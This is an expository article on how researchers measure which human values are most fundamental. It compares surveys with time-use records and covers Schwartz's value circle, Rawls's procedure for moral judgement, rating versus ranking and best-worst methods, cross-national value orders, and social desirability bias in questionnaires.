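# How researchers identify the most fundamental human values: surveys and behavioural records

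## What makes one value more fundamental than another, and two ways to find out

Human values are the broad goals and standards by which people judge what to do. Psychologists, sociologists, economists and moral philosophers study them, and much of their work concerns which values take priority. People care about honesty, comfort, their children and their standing with the neighbours, but they cannot pursue all of these at once, so researchers want to know which values people hold most deeply and for longest. The two ways to find out are to ask people and to infer the answer from what they have done and written for their own reasons.

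Surveys and behavioural records do not always give the same answer. Pew Research Center's *Family time is far more important than other aspects of life* (2023) reports that 73% of 5,079 American adults rated time with family as one of the most important things to them personally. No more than a third gave that rating to any of the other eight items, which included career success and religious practice. In the time diaries from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), which covers 2025, Americans aged 15 and over averaged 2.6 hours of television a day and 35 minutes of socialising. Adults whose youngest child was between 6 and 17 spent 47 minutes a day on childcare as their main activity. Someone who read only the diaries might well conclude that television matters more to Americans than family.

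The two surveys sampled different people, so these figures cannot show that anyone's use of time contradicted their own rating of family time. People can also rate family time highly without giving anything up, and most know which answer sounds decent. The diaries are limited because interviewers record one main activity for each stretch of the day, so a father who watches a film with his daughter may be recorded as watching television. The Bureau counts some of this overlap separately. Adults living with a child under 13 had a child in their care for 5.1 hours a day while doing something else, most often leisure. The record cannot settle whether such time counts as family time or leisure. Hours at work are just as hard to interpret, since a parent may be earning for the family's sake. Conduct alone does not identify the value behind it. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire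 human values* (2023) gives the example of churchgoing, which might express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence in the same person.

A value is a broad goal or standard, such as honesty or security, that a person uses to judge actions across many situations. In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, Schwartz (1994) counts security and independence as values, but not thirst or a liking for blue ties, because a value is a belief about what is desirable, applies across situations and is ranked by importance relative to other values. A moral precept is a rule of conduct that expresses a value, as "keep your promises" expresses honesty.

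In active elicitation, researchers learn people's values by asking them questions or giving them choices. The data include importance ratings on a questionnaire, judgments about invented dilemmas, and the amount a person would agree to pay to protect a river. In passive inference, researchers infer values from records of behaviour or writing that people did not produce in response to the researcher, such as donation records or old letters. Time diaries fall between the two, because an interviewer asks for them but the question is about what the person did yesterday, not what the person cares about.

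### What "fundamental" can mean

People use "fundamental" for at least six properties, and a value can have some of them without the others. Researchers would therefore have to decide what they mean by the word even if the two methods agreed perfectly. The simplest property is importance, which is how highly people rate or rank a value against others when asked.

A person may also hold a value for its own sake, not as a means to something else. The usual way to find such values is to keep asking why something is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of helping people in need. Helping them is good because it is good to satisfy their needs, and that is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. The questions end when the person can only reply that the thing "just is" good. The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed another check,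 which was to imagine the thing existing entirely alone and ask whether its existence would still be good. Asking why does not, however, separate moral values from other values. Someone may think, with no further reason to offer, that health is good for whoever has it, and still deny that a villain's good health is a good thing.

Something can support other values even if nobody wants it for its own sake, so these are separate properties. Asked why they want money, a person may name only what it buys, yet without money they would lose much of what they care about.

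Values also differ in how often a person puts them first when they conflict. Someone who rates honesty and kindness equally high still has to decide what to tell a friend about a bad manuscript. A value that regularly comes first in such cases has some claim to be fundamental, whatever its rating. Depth here means how far a person holds a value for its own sake, bases other values on it and refuses to trade it away.

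A value may also be common to most or all societies, and it may be durable. Durability is how well a value, or its place in the order, survives time and changed circumstances. A value can have either property without the other. For example, a single small sect may have kept a value for a thousand years that few other people hold.

Obedience in children shows that a value can have some of these properties and lack others. The World Values Survey, an international research programme that began in 1981, asks which qualities children should learn at home. Respondents can choose up to five, according to the question wording in King's College London's *Parenting priorities* (2023). UK in the World Values Survey's *Good manners, obedience and unselfishness* reports that 50% of Britons chose obedience in 1998 and 11% in 2022, moving it from fifth place to tenth. Since respondents can choose only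 five qualities, one can lose votes merely because others have gained appeal. Still, such a large fall suggests that obedience is not a durable value, at least in Britain.

Societies also disagree about how important it is for children to be obedient. The psychologist Heejung Park used data on 227,431 parents in 90 nations and found that independence in children was more popular in richer and better educated nations, and obedience in poorer and less educated ones. The essay *World Value Drift* quotes an analysis of the World Values Survey in which variation between countries in the importance of children's obedience rose by 42%.

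Yet many other values arguably depend on obedience, even if obedience itself is not widely shared or lasting. Schwartz places obedience and honouring parents under the broader value of conformity, which he traces to the need for people who live together to restrain impulses that would hurt others. A small child who ignored every warning might not live long enough to acquire other values.

### The Schwartz circle

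Much of the survey research on value priorities uses a scheme that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz built from three requirements: the needs of individuals as living creatures, coordination between people, and the survival and welfare of groups. People turn these requirements into goals they can talk about, and Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* sorts the goals into ten values.

| Value | Central goal | Examples |
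|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Tolerance and care for all people and for nature | Equality, social justice |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one often deals with | Honest, helpful |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Humble, devout |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Obedient, honouring parents |
| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society | National security, social order |
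| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Wealth, authority |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Ambitious, capable |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Enjoying life |
| Stimulation | Novelty and challenge | Daring, an exciting life |
| Self-direction | Independence in thought and action | Creativity, freedom |

The rows follow the order of a circle, so self-direction in the bottom row is next to universalism in the top row. Tradition and conformity share one segment. Schwartz placed the values by asking what happens when a person pursues two of them at once. Seeking success for oneself tends to get in the way of helping others, so achievement is opposite benevolence. Seeking novelty undermines custom, so stimulation is opposite tradition. Achievement and power are side by side because pursuing one usually helps the other. The circle can be summarised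 as two broad oppositions: self-enhancement (power and achievement) against self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence), and openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) against conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement.

The circular arrangement can be tested because it implies that if an attitude correlates most strongly with one value, its correlations with the others should decrease steadily in both directions around the circle. In the European Social Survey of 2002–3, more than 35,000 respondents rated how much they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Those who valued universalism or hedonism more tended to agree, while those who valued conformity or tradition more tended to disagree, much as Schwartz expected. He reports evidence for the circular structure in samples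 from 67 nations.

This evidence shows which values fit together, but two people who share the same circular structure of values can still have opposite priorities. To find the order of priority, Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, averaged importance ratings from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 nations. Benevolence ranked first, self-direction and universalism tied for second, and power ranked last. Schoolteachers in 56 nations and students in 54 produced nearly the same order. Schwartz and Bardi concede that such ratings might be lip service, but they cite studies that connect the ratings to behaviour.

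In surveys, people across the world give a low rating to wealth, one of the items under power. Wealth does better on other tests of how fundamental a value is. It pays for safety, schooling and gifts to friends, so it supports values that rank far above it. People usually give less importance to values they cannot attain, but Schwartz notes that the reverse is true of power and security, which matter more to people in economic hardship than to those who are comfortable. Wealth may therefore rate low partly because the respondents had enough of it.

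The ranking also depends on where the researcher draws the lines between values. Schwartz always held that the circle of values is a continuum and that any division of it is somewhat arbitrary. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided it more finely, into nineteen values, and tested the result on 6,059 people in ten countries. They split power into three values: dominance over people, control of material resources, and "face", the protection of one's public image. They split security into personal and societal security. Finer divisions can reveal differences that a single score for "security" would hide. In an earlier study of Italy, Spain and Germany that they cite, concern for the stability of society strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for one's own safety did not predict it at all.

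Two other theories classify values differently and focus more closely on morality. Moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, traces moral judgement to a few intuitive concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Its proponents hold that evolution predisposed everyone to these concerns and that cultures develop some more than others. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry's theory of morality-as-cooperation treats moral rules as solutions to recurrent problems of cooperation. It predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of conduct: helping kin, loyalty to one's group, returning favours, bravery, deference to superiors, fair division and respect for property.

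### What people hold fundamental and what is right

All three theories describe what people value, but none shows that people are right to value it. Even if a village has for centuries prized obedience to its elders above everything else, and for its own sake, an outsider can still ask whether the villagers ought to obey, and more facts about the village will not settle the question. Knight says in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so there is little choice but to justify them by some appeal to human judgement. The difficulty is then deciding whose judgements count, and how.

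In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), the American philosopher John Rawls compared ethics with inductive logic, the study of when evidence supports a conclusion. Logicians look for the rules implicit in the sound inferences people already make, and Rawls proposed a procedure for finding the principles implicit in sound moral decisions. He began by describing a competent judge, who has at least normal intelligence, knows the facts of the case, keeps an open mind, watches for his own prejudices and can imagine each interest at stake as if it were his own. Rawls refused to define competence by the principles a judge accepts, because agreement among judges picked for their principles would prove nothing.

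He accepted only what he called considered judgements from these judges, and he set seven conditions for them. The judge must be safe from the consequences of the verdict and have nothing to gain by it. The case must involve a real conflict of interests, not a hypothetical one. The judge must have carefully examined the facts and heard all sides, and must feel certain of the verdict. Competent judges at other times and places must have decided similar cases in the same way. Finally, the verdict must not come from deliberately applying an ethical principle, because nobody can fairly test a principle against verdicts it produced.

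These conditions exclude much of the data that value researchers collect. Rating honesty as supremely important is not a judgement on a case, and an invented dilemma involves no actual conflict. Settled disputes and court rulings come much closer to meeting the conditions, and Rawls looks for the judgements he wants in legal procedure and common-sense morality.

The next step is to find an "explication", Rawls's term for a set of principles that would lead anyone who applied them intelligently and consistently to the same verdicts as the judges, case by case. The principles should be few and in ordinary language. Rawls calls this inquiry empirical, but it does not try to explain what causes the judges to decide as they do. A critic can show that an explication is unsatisfactory by finding considered judgements that the principles contradict or cannot produce.

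Rawls wanted three reasons to accept a principle besides its fit with the verdicts. Competent judges should come to accept it freely after open criticism. It should help them settle questions that trouble them, such as the justification of punishment. It should also sometimes lead them to give up a judgement. For example, people often blame someone for a character trait that the person could not have avoided even by choosing to. Rawls observed that when someone points out that this conflicts with the rule against condemning people for such traits, they frequently withdraw the blame and keep the rule.

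Computer scientists have since built a partial version of Rawls's procedure. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained a language model on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, mostly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. On examples outside its training data, the model's answers matched the workers' 92.8% of the time, which is good evidence that the judgements follow a pattern. But the situations are written descriptions rather than live disputes, and the model produces verdicts on particular cases instead of the principles Rawls wanted. Jiang and colleagues also found that the model had absorbed pervasive biases, and they argue that principles from outside the data must help to correct them.

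If the judgements themselves are biased, it is unclear why anyone should be bound by a principle that fits them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Richard Brandt's version of this objection, that a person's initial confidence in a belief is no sign that the belief deserves it. Peter Singer suspected that some of this confidence comes from evolution. Many people recoil from pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, yet accept diverting the trolley onto another track where it kills one person. Singer's explanation is that humans evolved in conditions where killing happened at close quarters. If he is right, even unanimous horror at the footbridge case would reflect our ancestry and would not justify a moral principle. Records of conduct can't justify one either, since slaveholding was once common and persisted for centuries.

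In *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, O'Neil replies to Singer and another critic, R. M. Hare, that objectivity in ethics, as in science, requires only a rational procedure for justifying principles. He also argues that an appeal to consensus is unavoidable at some point. This second claim is more persuasive, although an unavoidable starting point can still be a bad one. A philosopher who dismisses other people's opinions and consults his own is still relying on opinion, and his is not obviously more reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and framing of cases swayed professional philosophers too.

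Rawls's later method, reflective equilibrium, allows for this. A person revises their principles and judgements in light of each other until they agree, taking into account any other relevant theory, including Singer's evolutionary one. Some philosophers now include the public's views, using survey data or interviews. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit presented their account of social disadvantage to the people they interviewed and revised it in response. A ranking of values can serve as evidence of the views people start with, and a theorist who kept ignoring it would owe them an explanation, but it cannot by itself justify the value ranked first.

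## Ranking values with ratings, rankings and forced choices

Researchers can find how a person orders their values by asking them to rank the values, by asking them to rate each value and sorting the ratings, or by offering many small choices and counting how often they choose each value. These methods reflect different ideas of what a value is. The anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn called values conceptions of the desirable, and on that view people can judge each value separately. The psychologist Milton Rokeach thought of a value as a preference for one way of living or acting over its opposite, so measuring it requires a comparison. In *Two of a kind*, Moors, Vriens and colleagues (2016) link the long dispute between ratings and rankings to these two definitions.

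### Rokeach's two lists

Rokeach's Value Survey has two lists of eighteen values each. The "terminal" values are conditions a person might want to live in, such as freedom, equality, a comfortable life or world peace. The "instrumental" values are ways of behaving, such as being honest, obedient, forgiving or polite. Respondents rank the values in each list from 1 (most important) to 18 (least important), and researchers average the ranks to describe a group.

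The task is laborious because ranking eighteen items means deciding the order of 153 pairs. It also omits some important comparisons, such as honesty against freedom, because the two values are on different lists. By classing honesty as a means and freedom as an end, Rokeach decided in advance which values people hold for their own sake, something a researcher might want to find out.

Schwartz, in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, objects that no theory guided the choice of Rokeach's items, and that the lists omit tradition and power. Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, note that some items, such as happiness, are emotional states rather than goals. The items are also single words or short phrases, so their meaning can easily change in translation. In a Dutch panel that has used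 Rokeach's items since 2008, "family security" became "the family", which leaves out the idea of security.

### The Schwartz questionnaires

The Schwartz Value Survey asks people to rate 57 values, each with a short explanation. "Creativity", for example, is explained as "uniqueness, imagination". Lee, Soutar and Louviere describe the procedure in *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*. Respondents first pick the value that matters most as a guiding principle in their life and rate it. Next they pick the value most opposed to their own and rate it −1 or, if none is opposed, rate the least important value 0 or 1. They then rate the other 55 on a scale where 0 means not important, 3 important, 6 very important and 7 of supreme importance. The scale has more points for values people approve of because, in pretests, people made most of their distinctions among those values.

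A person's score for each of the ten broad values is the average of their ratings of that value's items. Power, for example, combines social power, authority, wealth and preserving one's public image. Schwartz and Bardi exclude eleven items from the scoring, among them true friendship, mature love and meaning in life, because the meaning of these items varied across cultures. Excluding them makes sense for comparing countries, but it means the ten scores won't show that someone's deepest commitment is to a friend.

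People with little schooling found it hard to rate abstract nouns, so Schwartz's team designed the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which never mentions values as its topic. Each item is a short description of a person. One portrait for power begins "It is important to him to be rich" and adds that he wants a lot of money and expensive things. Respondents say how much this person is like them by choosing one of six answers, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all", which the researcher converts to numbers. Schwartz had respondents compare the portrait to themselves, rather than themselves to the portrait, because the reverse might start them thinking about all their own characteristics, most of which have nothing to do with the portrait.

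The team simplified the wording until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item. Schwartz estimated that the 21-item version he proposed for the European Social Survey would take five or six minutes. The drawback of such a short version is that nine of the ten values get only two items each. A later version measures the nineteen narrower values with three items each. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch tested it on 53,472 people and found that it measured fifteen of the nineteen reliably in the vast majority of groups.

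The rating survey and the portraits give very similar averages for groups but much less consistent scores for individuals. When Israeli students answered both, the two sets of averages for the ten values correlated at 0.95, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For German students the correlation was 0.99. Across individual Israeli students, the two measures of the same value correlated at between 0.44 (conformity) and 0.70 (stimulation). These correlations are lower partly because each score is based on only a few answers, which makes it noisy. Still, a student who scored high on conformity in one questionnaire could easily score in the middle on the other.

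### Centring

Some people tend to give higher ratings than others. Suppose Ana rates honesty 6, loyalty 6 and pleasure 5, while Ben rates them 4, 3 and 2. Judged by the raw ratings, honesty matters more to Ana than to Ben. Centring subtracts each person's average rating from each of their ratings, which leaves only their relative priorities.

| | Honesty | Loyalty | Pleasure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
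| Ana's ratings | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.67 |
| Ana, centred | +0.33 | +0.33 | −0.67 | 0 |
| Ben's ratings | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Ben, centred | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Ben rates honesty lower than Ana does, but gives it a higher relative priority (+1 against +0.33). Schwartz recommends adjusting for each person's average because he thinks trade-offs between values guide behaviour. If being honest means giving up some pleasure, what Ben does depends on how far apart he rates the two, not on how high his ratings are overall. This adjustment, called centring, preserves the distances between ratings, so Ben's still span two points and Ana's still span one. Schwartz treats this difference in spread as real because he thinks some people discriminate more sharply among their values than others. When he studies how values correlate with something else, he more often keeps the raw ratings and controls statistically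 for each person's average, which serves the same purpose.

A respondent's average depends on the list of items. If a questionnaire has five items for universalism and two for stimulation, committed universalists will have high averages, and all their centred scores will drop. Smallenbroek and colleagues avoid this by first averaging the items within each value, then averaging those value scores.

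Lee and colleagues mention a more serious objection: centring may remove true differences. Ana may use the high end of the scale more readily than Ben, or she may care more than he does about nearly everything. The centred scores are the same in either case.

### Best-worst scaling and paired choices

Best-worst scaling does away with the rating scale. In the version that Lee and colleagues built, respondents see eleven small sets of values and mark the most and the least important in each. Three items together stand for each value. One set includes "Helpful, honest, forgiving" for benevolence and "Clean, national security, social order" for security, so a person who cares about national security but not about cleanliness has to take them as a package. The researchers balance the sets so that every value appears equally often and meets every other value equally often. The score for a value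 is

(times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) ÷ times shown.

If someone sees benevolence six times and picks it as best four times and as worst once, its score is (4 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.5. Scores run from −1 to +1. A value scores 0 if the person never picks it, or if they pick it as best three times and as worst three times, although the second pattern suggests a much less settled opinion.

To estimate how far apart two values are, researchers can use a random utility model, in which the chance of choosing an option rises with its value to the chooser, with some random error. If value A has strength a and value B has strength b, a standard form of the model is

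P(A over B) = exp(a) ÷ (exp(a) + exp(b)),

where exp is the exponential function. Only the difference between a and b affects the result, and a researcher can work backwards from a choice rate P to that difference:

a − b = ln(P ÷ (1 − P)).

If people choose honesty over loyalty 73% of the time, the gap is ln(0.73 ÷ 0.27), or about 1. An even split gives a gap of 0, and a rate of 88% gives a gap of about 2. Researchers can test the model by checking whether the gaps add. If people choose honesty over loyalty 73% of the time and loyalty over pleasure 73% of the time, they should choose honesty over pleasure about 88% of the time.

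Moors and colleagues apply the same idea to longer lists. The chance that a person picks A first is exp(a), where a is the strength of A, divided by the sum of the exponentials of the strengths of all items on the list. For the next pick, the sum covers only the remaining items. When the person picks the least important item, each strength has a minus sign in the formula.

However, a choice rate for a whole population does not show how firmly individuals hold a value. If 73% of choices favour honesty, everyone may lean towards honesty but waver, or 73% of people may always choose it while the rest never do. Researchers can only tell these cases apart by giving the same person the same choice several times.

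### Do people have an order to report?

People asked to rank five values will produce a ranking even if they had none in mind. Jacoby (2011), in *Measuring Value Choices*, tested whether such rankings reflect an order people already had in mind, using a survey of 1,000 American adults around the 2006 congressional election. In October, respondents saw freedom, equality, economic security, morality and social order in all ten possible groups of three. They picked the most and least important value in each group, and so compared every pair of values three times. After the election, they ranked all five directly.

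Jacoby reasoned that people with a real order of values should give the same answer each time a pair comes up. Of the 812 respondents who completed all the groups of three, 83.5% did so for at least five of the ten pairs, but nobody did so for all ten. Someone answering at random would be consistent on two or three pairs on average. Their choices should also be transitive, so anyone who puts freedom above morality and morality above equality should put freedom above equality. About 70% of respondents were fully transitive, whereas deciding each of the ten pairs by coin toss would produce a transitive set about 12% of the time. Most people seem to have something like an order, though not a rigid one.

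The median correlation between a person's choices and their own later direct ranking was 0.70, but for 12% of respondents the correlation was negative. Jacoby suspects that these mismatches come more from measurement error than from real changes of mind. If he is right, a single ranking is weak evidence of which values an individual considers fundamental.

Averages can also mislead. About 23% of respondents preferred morality to all four other values and 26% preferred it to none, so a middling average would describe neither group.

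### Ratings against rankings

Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, compared ratings with rankings using the 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. Respondents judged thirteen qualities that people might want in a child, such as honesty, obedience and curiosity. A random part of the sample rated each quality on a five-step scale. The others picked the three most desirable qualities and the single most desirable of those, then did the same for the least important. *The Measurement of Values for Children* reports results from the same experiment for 973 parents. Honesty came first and "acting like a child should" came last under both methods, and the two average orders correlated at 0.966.

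However, the rankings and ratings showed different relationships between the values. In the rankings, parents who favoured self-direction (responsibility, good judgement, curiosity) tended to put conformity (obedience, manners, cleanliness) low, so a single dimension could summarise the data. In the ratings, self-direction and conformity formed two dimensions with a positive correlation of 0.68. Whether a researcher concluded that the two values conflict or go together would therefore depend on which method they used.

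Both results partly reflect the method. Parents who rate everything highly create positive correlations among all the items. Rankings make the correlations more negative, because a parent can't move obedience up without moving something else down. One argument for the rankings is that parents' education, occupation, income, race and religion explained 44% of the variation in the ranked dimension and 27% in its rated equivalent. This is decent evidence that the rankings were less noisy, although the single dimension did not fit the ranking data very well.

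Moors and colleagues think ratings and rankings have more in common than such comparisons suggest. Most earlier studies gave the two methods to different people. Moors and colleagues questioned 5,492 members of a Dutch internet panel twice, at least two months apart, about seventeen aspects of a job, such as good pay or learning new skills. Some people rated both times, some ranked both times, and some switched. The researchers then analysed the ratings with a model that separates a person's overall level from their preferences among the items, much as centring does. Both methods revealed one group that cared most about the work itself, such as its interest and responsibility, and another that cared more about its rewards and conditions. The ratings also revealed a group that hardly distinguished between the items. The rankings were flawed too, because an item's place on the list affected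 how often people chose it.

Iijima, Okumura and colleagues (2020) gave 191 adolescents aged 12 to 15 both a rating task and a series of paired comparisons. The two methods again produced similar average rankings. But when the researchers grouped adolescents with similar priorities, the paired comparisons yielded ten groups and the ratings five. They conclude that paired comparisons capture more of the variety in people's values. The ten groups averaged only about nineteen people each, so the exact number of groups deserves little weight. A more informative difference is that one of the rating groups scored high on every value, which cannot happen with paired comparisons because each choice favours one value over another.

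Best-worst scaling has done well in similar tests. Lee and colleagues randomly assigned members of an Australian consumer panel to the Schwartz Value Survey (202 people) or the best-worst task (404 people). Benevolence came first and power last in both. In the ratings, universalism, security, self-direction and conformity all averaged 4.36. The best-worst scores separated them slightly, from 0.18 for self-direction to 0.06 for security.

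The respondents also reported how often they did twenty things, each of which expressed a particular value. A good measure of a value should correlate with behaviour that expresses that value and not with other behaviour. The raw ratings produced 86 significant correlations between a value and behaviour expressing a different one, while the best-worst scores produced 28. When Lee and colleagues adjusted the ratings for each person's average, the number fell to 20. Forced choice therefore did much better than raw ratings but no better than adjusted ones. Most of its benefit seems to come from making the scores relative, which researchers can also do with ratings after the survey is finished.

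Lee, Sneddon and colleagues (2019), in *Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach*, extended the method to the nineteen narrower values and added one for animal welfare. Their three studies, of 784, 439 and 383 people, supported the circular arrangement. In the third, the scores were also consistent with those from the portraits and with behaviour that expresses the values.

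### What forced choice gains and loses

Forced choice has practical advantages. Respondents can't rate every value as very important, which removes one common response style. Translators need words only for "most" and "least", not for several degrees of importance. In the Australian study, the questionnaire with the best-worst task took 12 minutes less on average than the one with the Schwartz Value Survey, presumably in part because it had fewer items.

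Forced choices don't measure how much a person cares about values overall. Adding 5 to the strength of every value in the paired-choice formula leaves every probability unchanged. Someone who would go to prison for honesty, for loyalty or for equality can therefore get the same scores as someone who cares little about any of them, if the gaps between the values are the same. A best-worst task never collects this information, so Lee and colleagues are too generous when they say that their method avoids the loss of information that comes with adjusting ratings. The overall level may well be worth knowing because, as Moors and colleagues point out, people who rate every aspect of work as important may be people to whom work is important.

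Forced choice cannot record rejection either. In the Schwartz Value Survey, respondents can mark a value as opposed to their principles, but a value ranked last might be one the respondent despises or one they only like less than the others. Forced choice also cannot record ties, so a person who values honesty and loyalty equally still has to put one of them lower. Each value's score also depends on what else is on the list. Honesty will be chosen more often when the alternatives are wealth and excitement than when they are loyalty and justice.

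For most purposes, collecting ratings and centring them is probably safest, because the researcher then has both the relative priorities and the original levels. Forced choice is better when respondents are likely to rate everything near the top. Neither method shows whether a person would refuse to trade a value away, which requires a different kind of question.

### The order across nations

The Schwartz Value Survey provides the widest evidence on how nations order the ten values. The figures below are averages from Schwartz and Bardi, who centred each sample's ratings around 4.

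| Value | General samples, 13 nations | Teachers, 56 nations | Students, 54 nations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.72 | 4.68 | 4.59 |
| Self-direction | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.58 |
| Universalism | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.25 |
| Security | 4.38 | 4.25 | 3.99 |
| Conformity | 4.19 | 4.17 | 3.98 |
| Achievement | 3.85 | 3.85 | 4.02 |
| Hedonism | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.82 |
| Stimulation | 3.08 | 2.92 | 3.43 |
| Tradition | 2.85 | 3.02 | 2.73 |
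| Power | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.39 |

In the general samples, self-direction, universalism and security did not differ significantly, so the three are nearly tied just below benevolence. The gap between tradition and power is much larger.

Individual nations mostly follow the same order. Schwartz and Bardi correlated each of the thirteen nations' averages with those of the other twelve, and the correlations ranged from 0.80 for Chile to 0.97 for white South Africans, with a mean of 0.92. The order does not seem to depend much on the choice of items. When they randomly split the items for each value into two halves, the two orders correlated at 0.84 on average.

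Black African teachers and students were the main exception. They rated conformity highest and self-direction unusually low. Ugandan students' ratings correlated at only 0.57 with the worldwide student average. Some of the African data were unreliable, but noise can't fully explain the difference, because the African student samples correlated at 0.94 with one another. The thirteen general samples include no black Africans, since the only African sample among them was of employed white South Africans. The data therefore don't show that people everywhere put benevolence first.

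Because people in most nations give similar answers, a country's differences from the average can be more informative than its ranking of values. American students put benevolence first, as students do in most places, but they put achievement second and hedonism third, compared with fourth and seventh worldwide. Teachers in Singapore rated security slightly above benevolence. Their rating of benevolence was almost exactly the worldwide figure, so they stood out for the importance they gave to security.

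Schwartz and Bardi suggest that the common order of values reflects what groups need from their members. A group most needs people to cooperate with those close to them. It also needs effort and new ideas, and it has to allow enough self-indulgence that people do not withdraw. In their account, parents and leaders teach the values that keep a group going. Schwartz and Bardi consider this explanation plausible but offer no direct evidence for it. It also leaves open how much high ratings reflect what people have learned to approve of rather than what they would choose for themselves.

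More recent surveys give more consistent results for the lowest-ranked values than for the highest. *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* sorts respondents in two rounds of the European Social Survey by the value they put first. Universalism was typically the most popular and power the least. The share who put universalism first ranged from 2% in Lithuania to 32% in Finland, while the share who put power first never exceeded 1.9%. The share whose priorities did not fit the circle ran from 18.7% in Sweden to 54% in Israel.

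For *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (2025), Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave the 57-item portrait questionnaire to 9,590 people in China in 2023 and 2024 and centred their answers. Societal security ranked first, and the two forms of power that concern wealth and dominance ranked last. Societal security's rank is hard to compare with the older results, which have a single score for security. More than half of the respondents were under 18, so the order may not hold for Chinese adults.

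## How questionnaires distort the ranking

Schwartz and Bardi found that, across nations, benevolence ranks at the top and power at the bottom. Someone trying to make a good impression would give roughly the same order, so some of the ranking may reflect how people answer questionnaires rather than what they value. This doesn't make the ranking false, because kind people with no interest in power would give that order too.

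Some distortions change which value ranks first. Others preserve each person's ranking but make comparisons between people or countries unreliable, so a correction for one problem can be useless or harmful for another.

### Giving the answer that sounds best

Socially desirable responding is answering to win approval rather than to be accurate. Questions about values invite it because values are, by definition, what people consider desirable. *A Conceptual Framework for Understanding Variability in Student Perceptions* argues that the bias is strong for values that a society strongly encourages and weak for marginal ones. If so, the ranking is least trustworthy at the top, where researchers look for fundamental values.

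Researchers usually detect people's tendency to present themselves favourably by asking whether they agree with claims that are flattering but hard to believe. People who say that they never swear, or that they avoid listening when others talk privately, get a high score for "impression management". If they also rate benevolence highly, they may be faking both answers, or they may care about getting on with others and therefore really swear less and value kindness more.

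Schwartz and colleagues (1997), in *Value priorities and social desirability*, predicted that faking would raise people's ratings of all values and bring them closer to the ratings common in their surroundings. A real difference would appear mainly in values that favour social harmony, such as conformity, security and benevolence. Among 207 Israeli adults and 131 Finnish students, the results mostly fitted a real difference, with weak signs of faking. Danioni and Barni (2021), in *Value priorities, impression management and self-deceptive enhancement*, found much the same in 224 Italians, most of them young. These results are reassuring but not conclusive, because people who exaggerated their kindness but not their love of pleasure would produce the same pattern as a real difference.

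Some researchers use impression-management scores to correct other answers. *Can People With Higher Versus Lower Scores on Impression Management or Self-Monitoring* reports that these scales often fail to detect faking and partly or mostly measure real personality. Adjusting for them could therefore lower the benevolence scores of people who really are benevolent.

Elster, Bardi and colleagues (2026), in *On being better than average in values*, asked adults in three countries how much each of 57 portraits resembled them, and how much it resembled most other people. The table gives some of the averages, on a scale from 1 to 6.

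| Value | US: self | US: others | China: self | China: others | Malaysia: self | Malaysia: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.06 | 4.54 | 4.52 | 4.30 | 4.81 | 4.80 |
| Universalism | 4.66 | 4.14 | 4.41 | 4.07 | 4.52 | 4.53 |
| Hedonism | 4.55 | 4.71 | 4.34 | 4.38 | 4.21 | 4.59 |
| Achievement | 4.23 | 4.59 | 4.07 | 4.22 | 4.58 | 4.81 |
| Power | 2.99 | 4.07 | 3.45 | 4.03 | 3.30 | 4.19 |

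In all three countries, people thought power mattered much more to others than to themselves. If the samples were typical, people either understated their own interest in power or overestimated other people's. Elster and colleagues favour the second explanation, citing research in which people judged the values of friends and family quite accurately but misjudged those of distant groups.

People's ratings of others give a rough idea of how large the bias could be. If those ratings were entirely accurate and the self-ratings were not, benevolence would fall from first place to fifth in the American sample, and power would rise from tenth to eighth. In a sample of 227 Israeli students, benevolence would fall from second to eighth and power would rise from tenth to fifth. The usual ranking is therefore reliable only if people describe themselves more accurately than they describe strangers,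 which seems likely, though these data do not prove it.

Elster and colleagues put more weight on a correlation. They subtracted each person's rating for others from their self-rating, then correlated the difference with the self-rating. The correlation averaged 0.68 in a second American sample, whose 363 members rated others ten weeks after rating themselves, and between 0.43 and 0.58 in the other four samples. Elster and colleagues acknowledge that the self-rating is part of both quantities. This overlap can produce a high correlation even if people don't think the values they prize matter more to them than to others. If the two ratings were unrelated and equally spread out, the correlation would be 1 ÷ √2, or about 0.71, without any such bias. The correlation would also stay the same if every respondent rated others two points higher.

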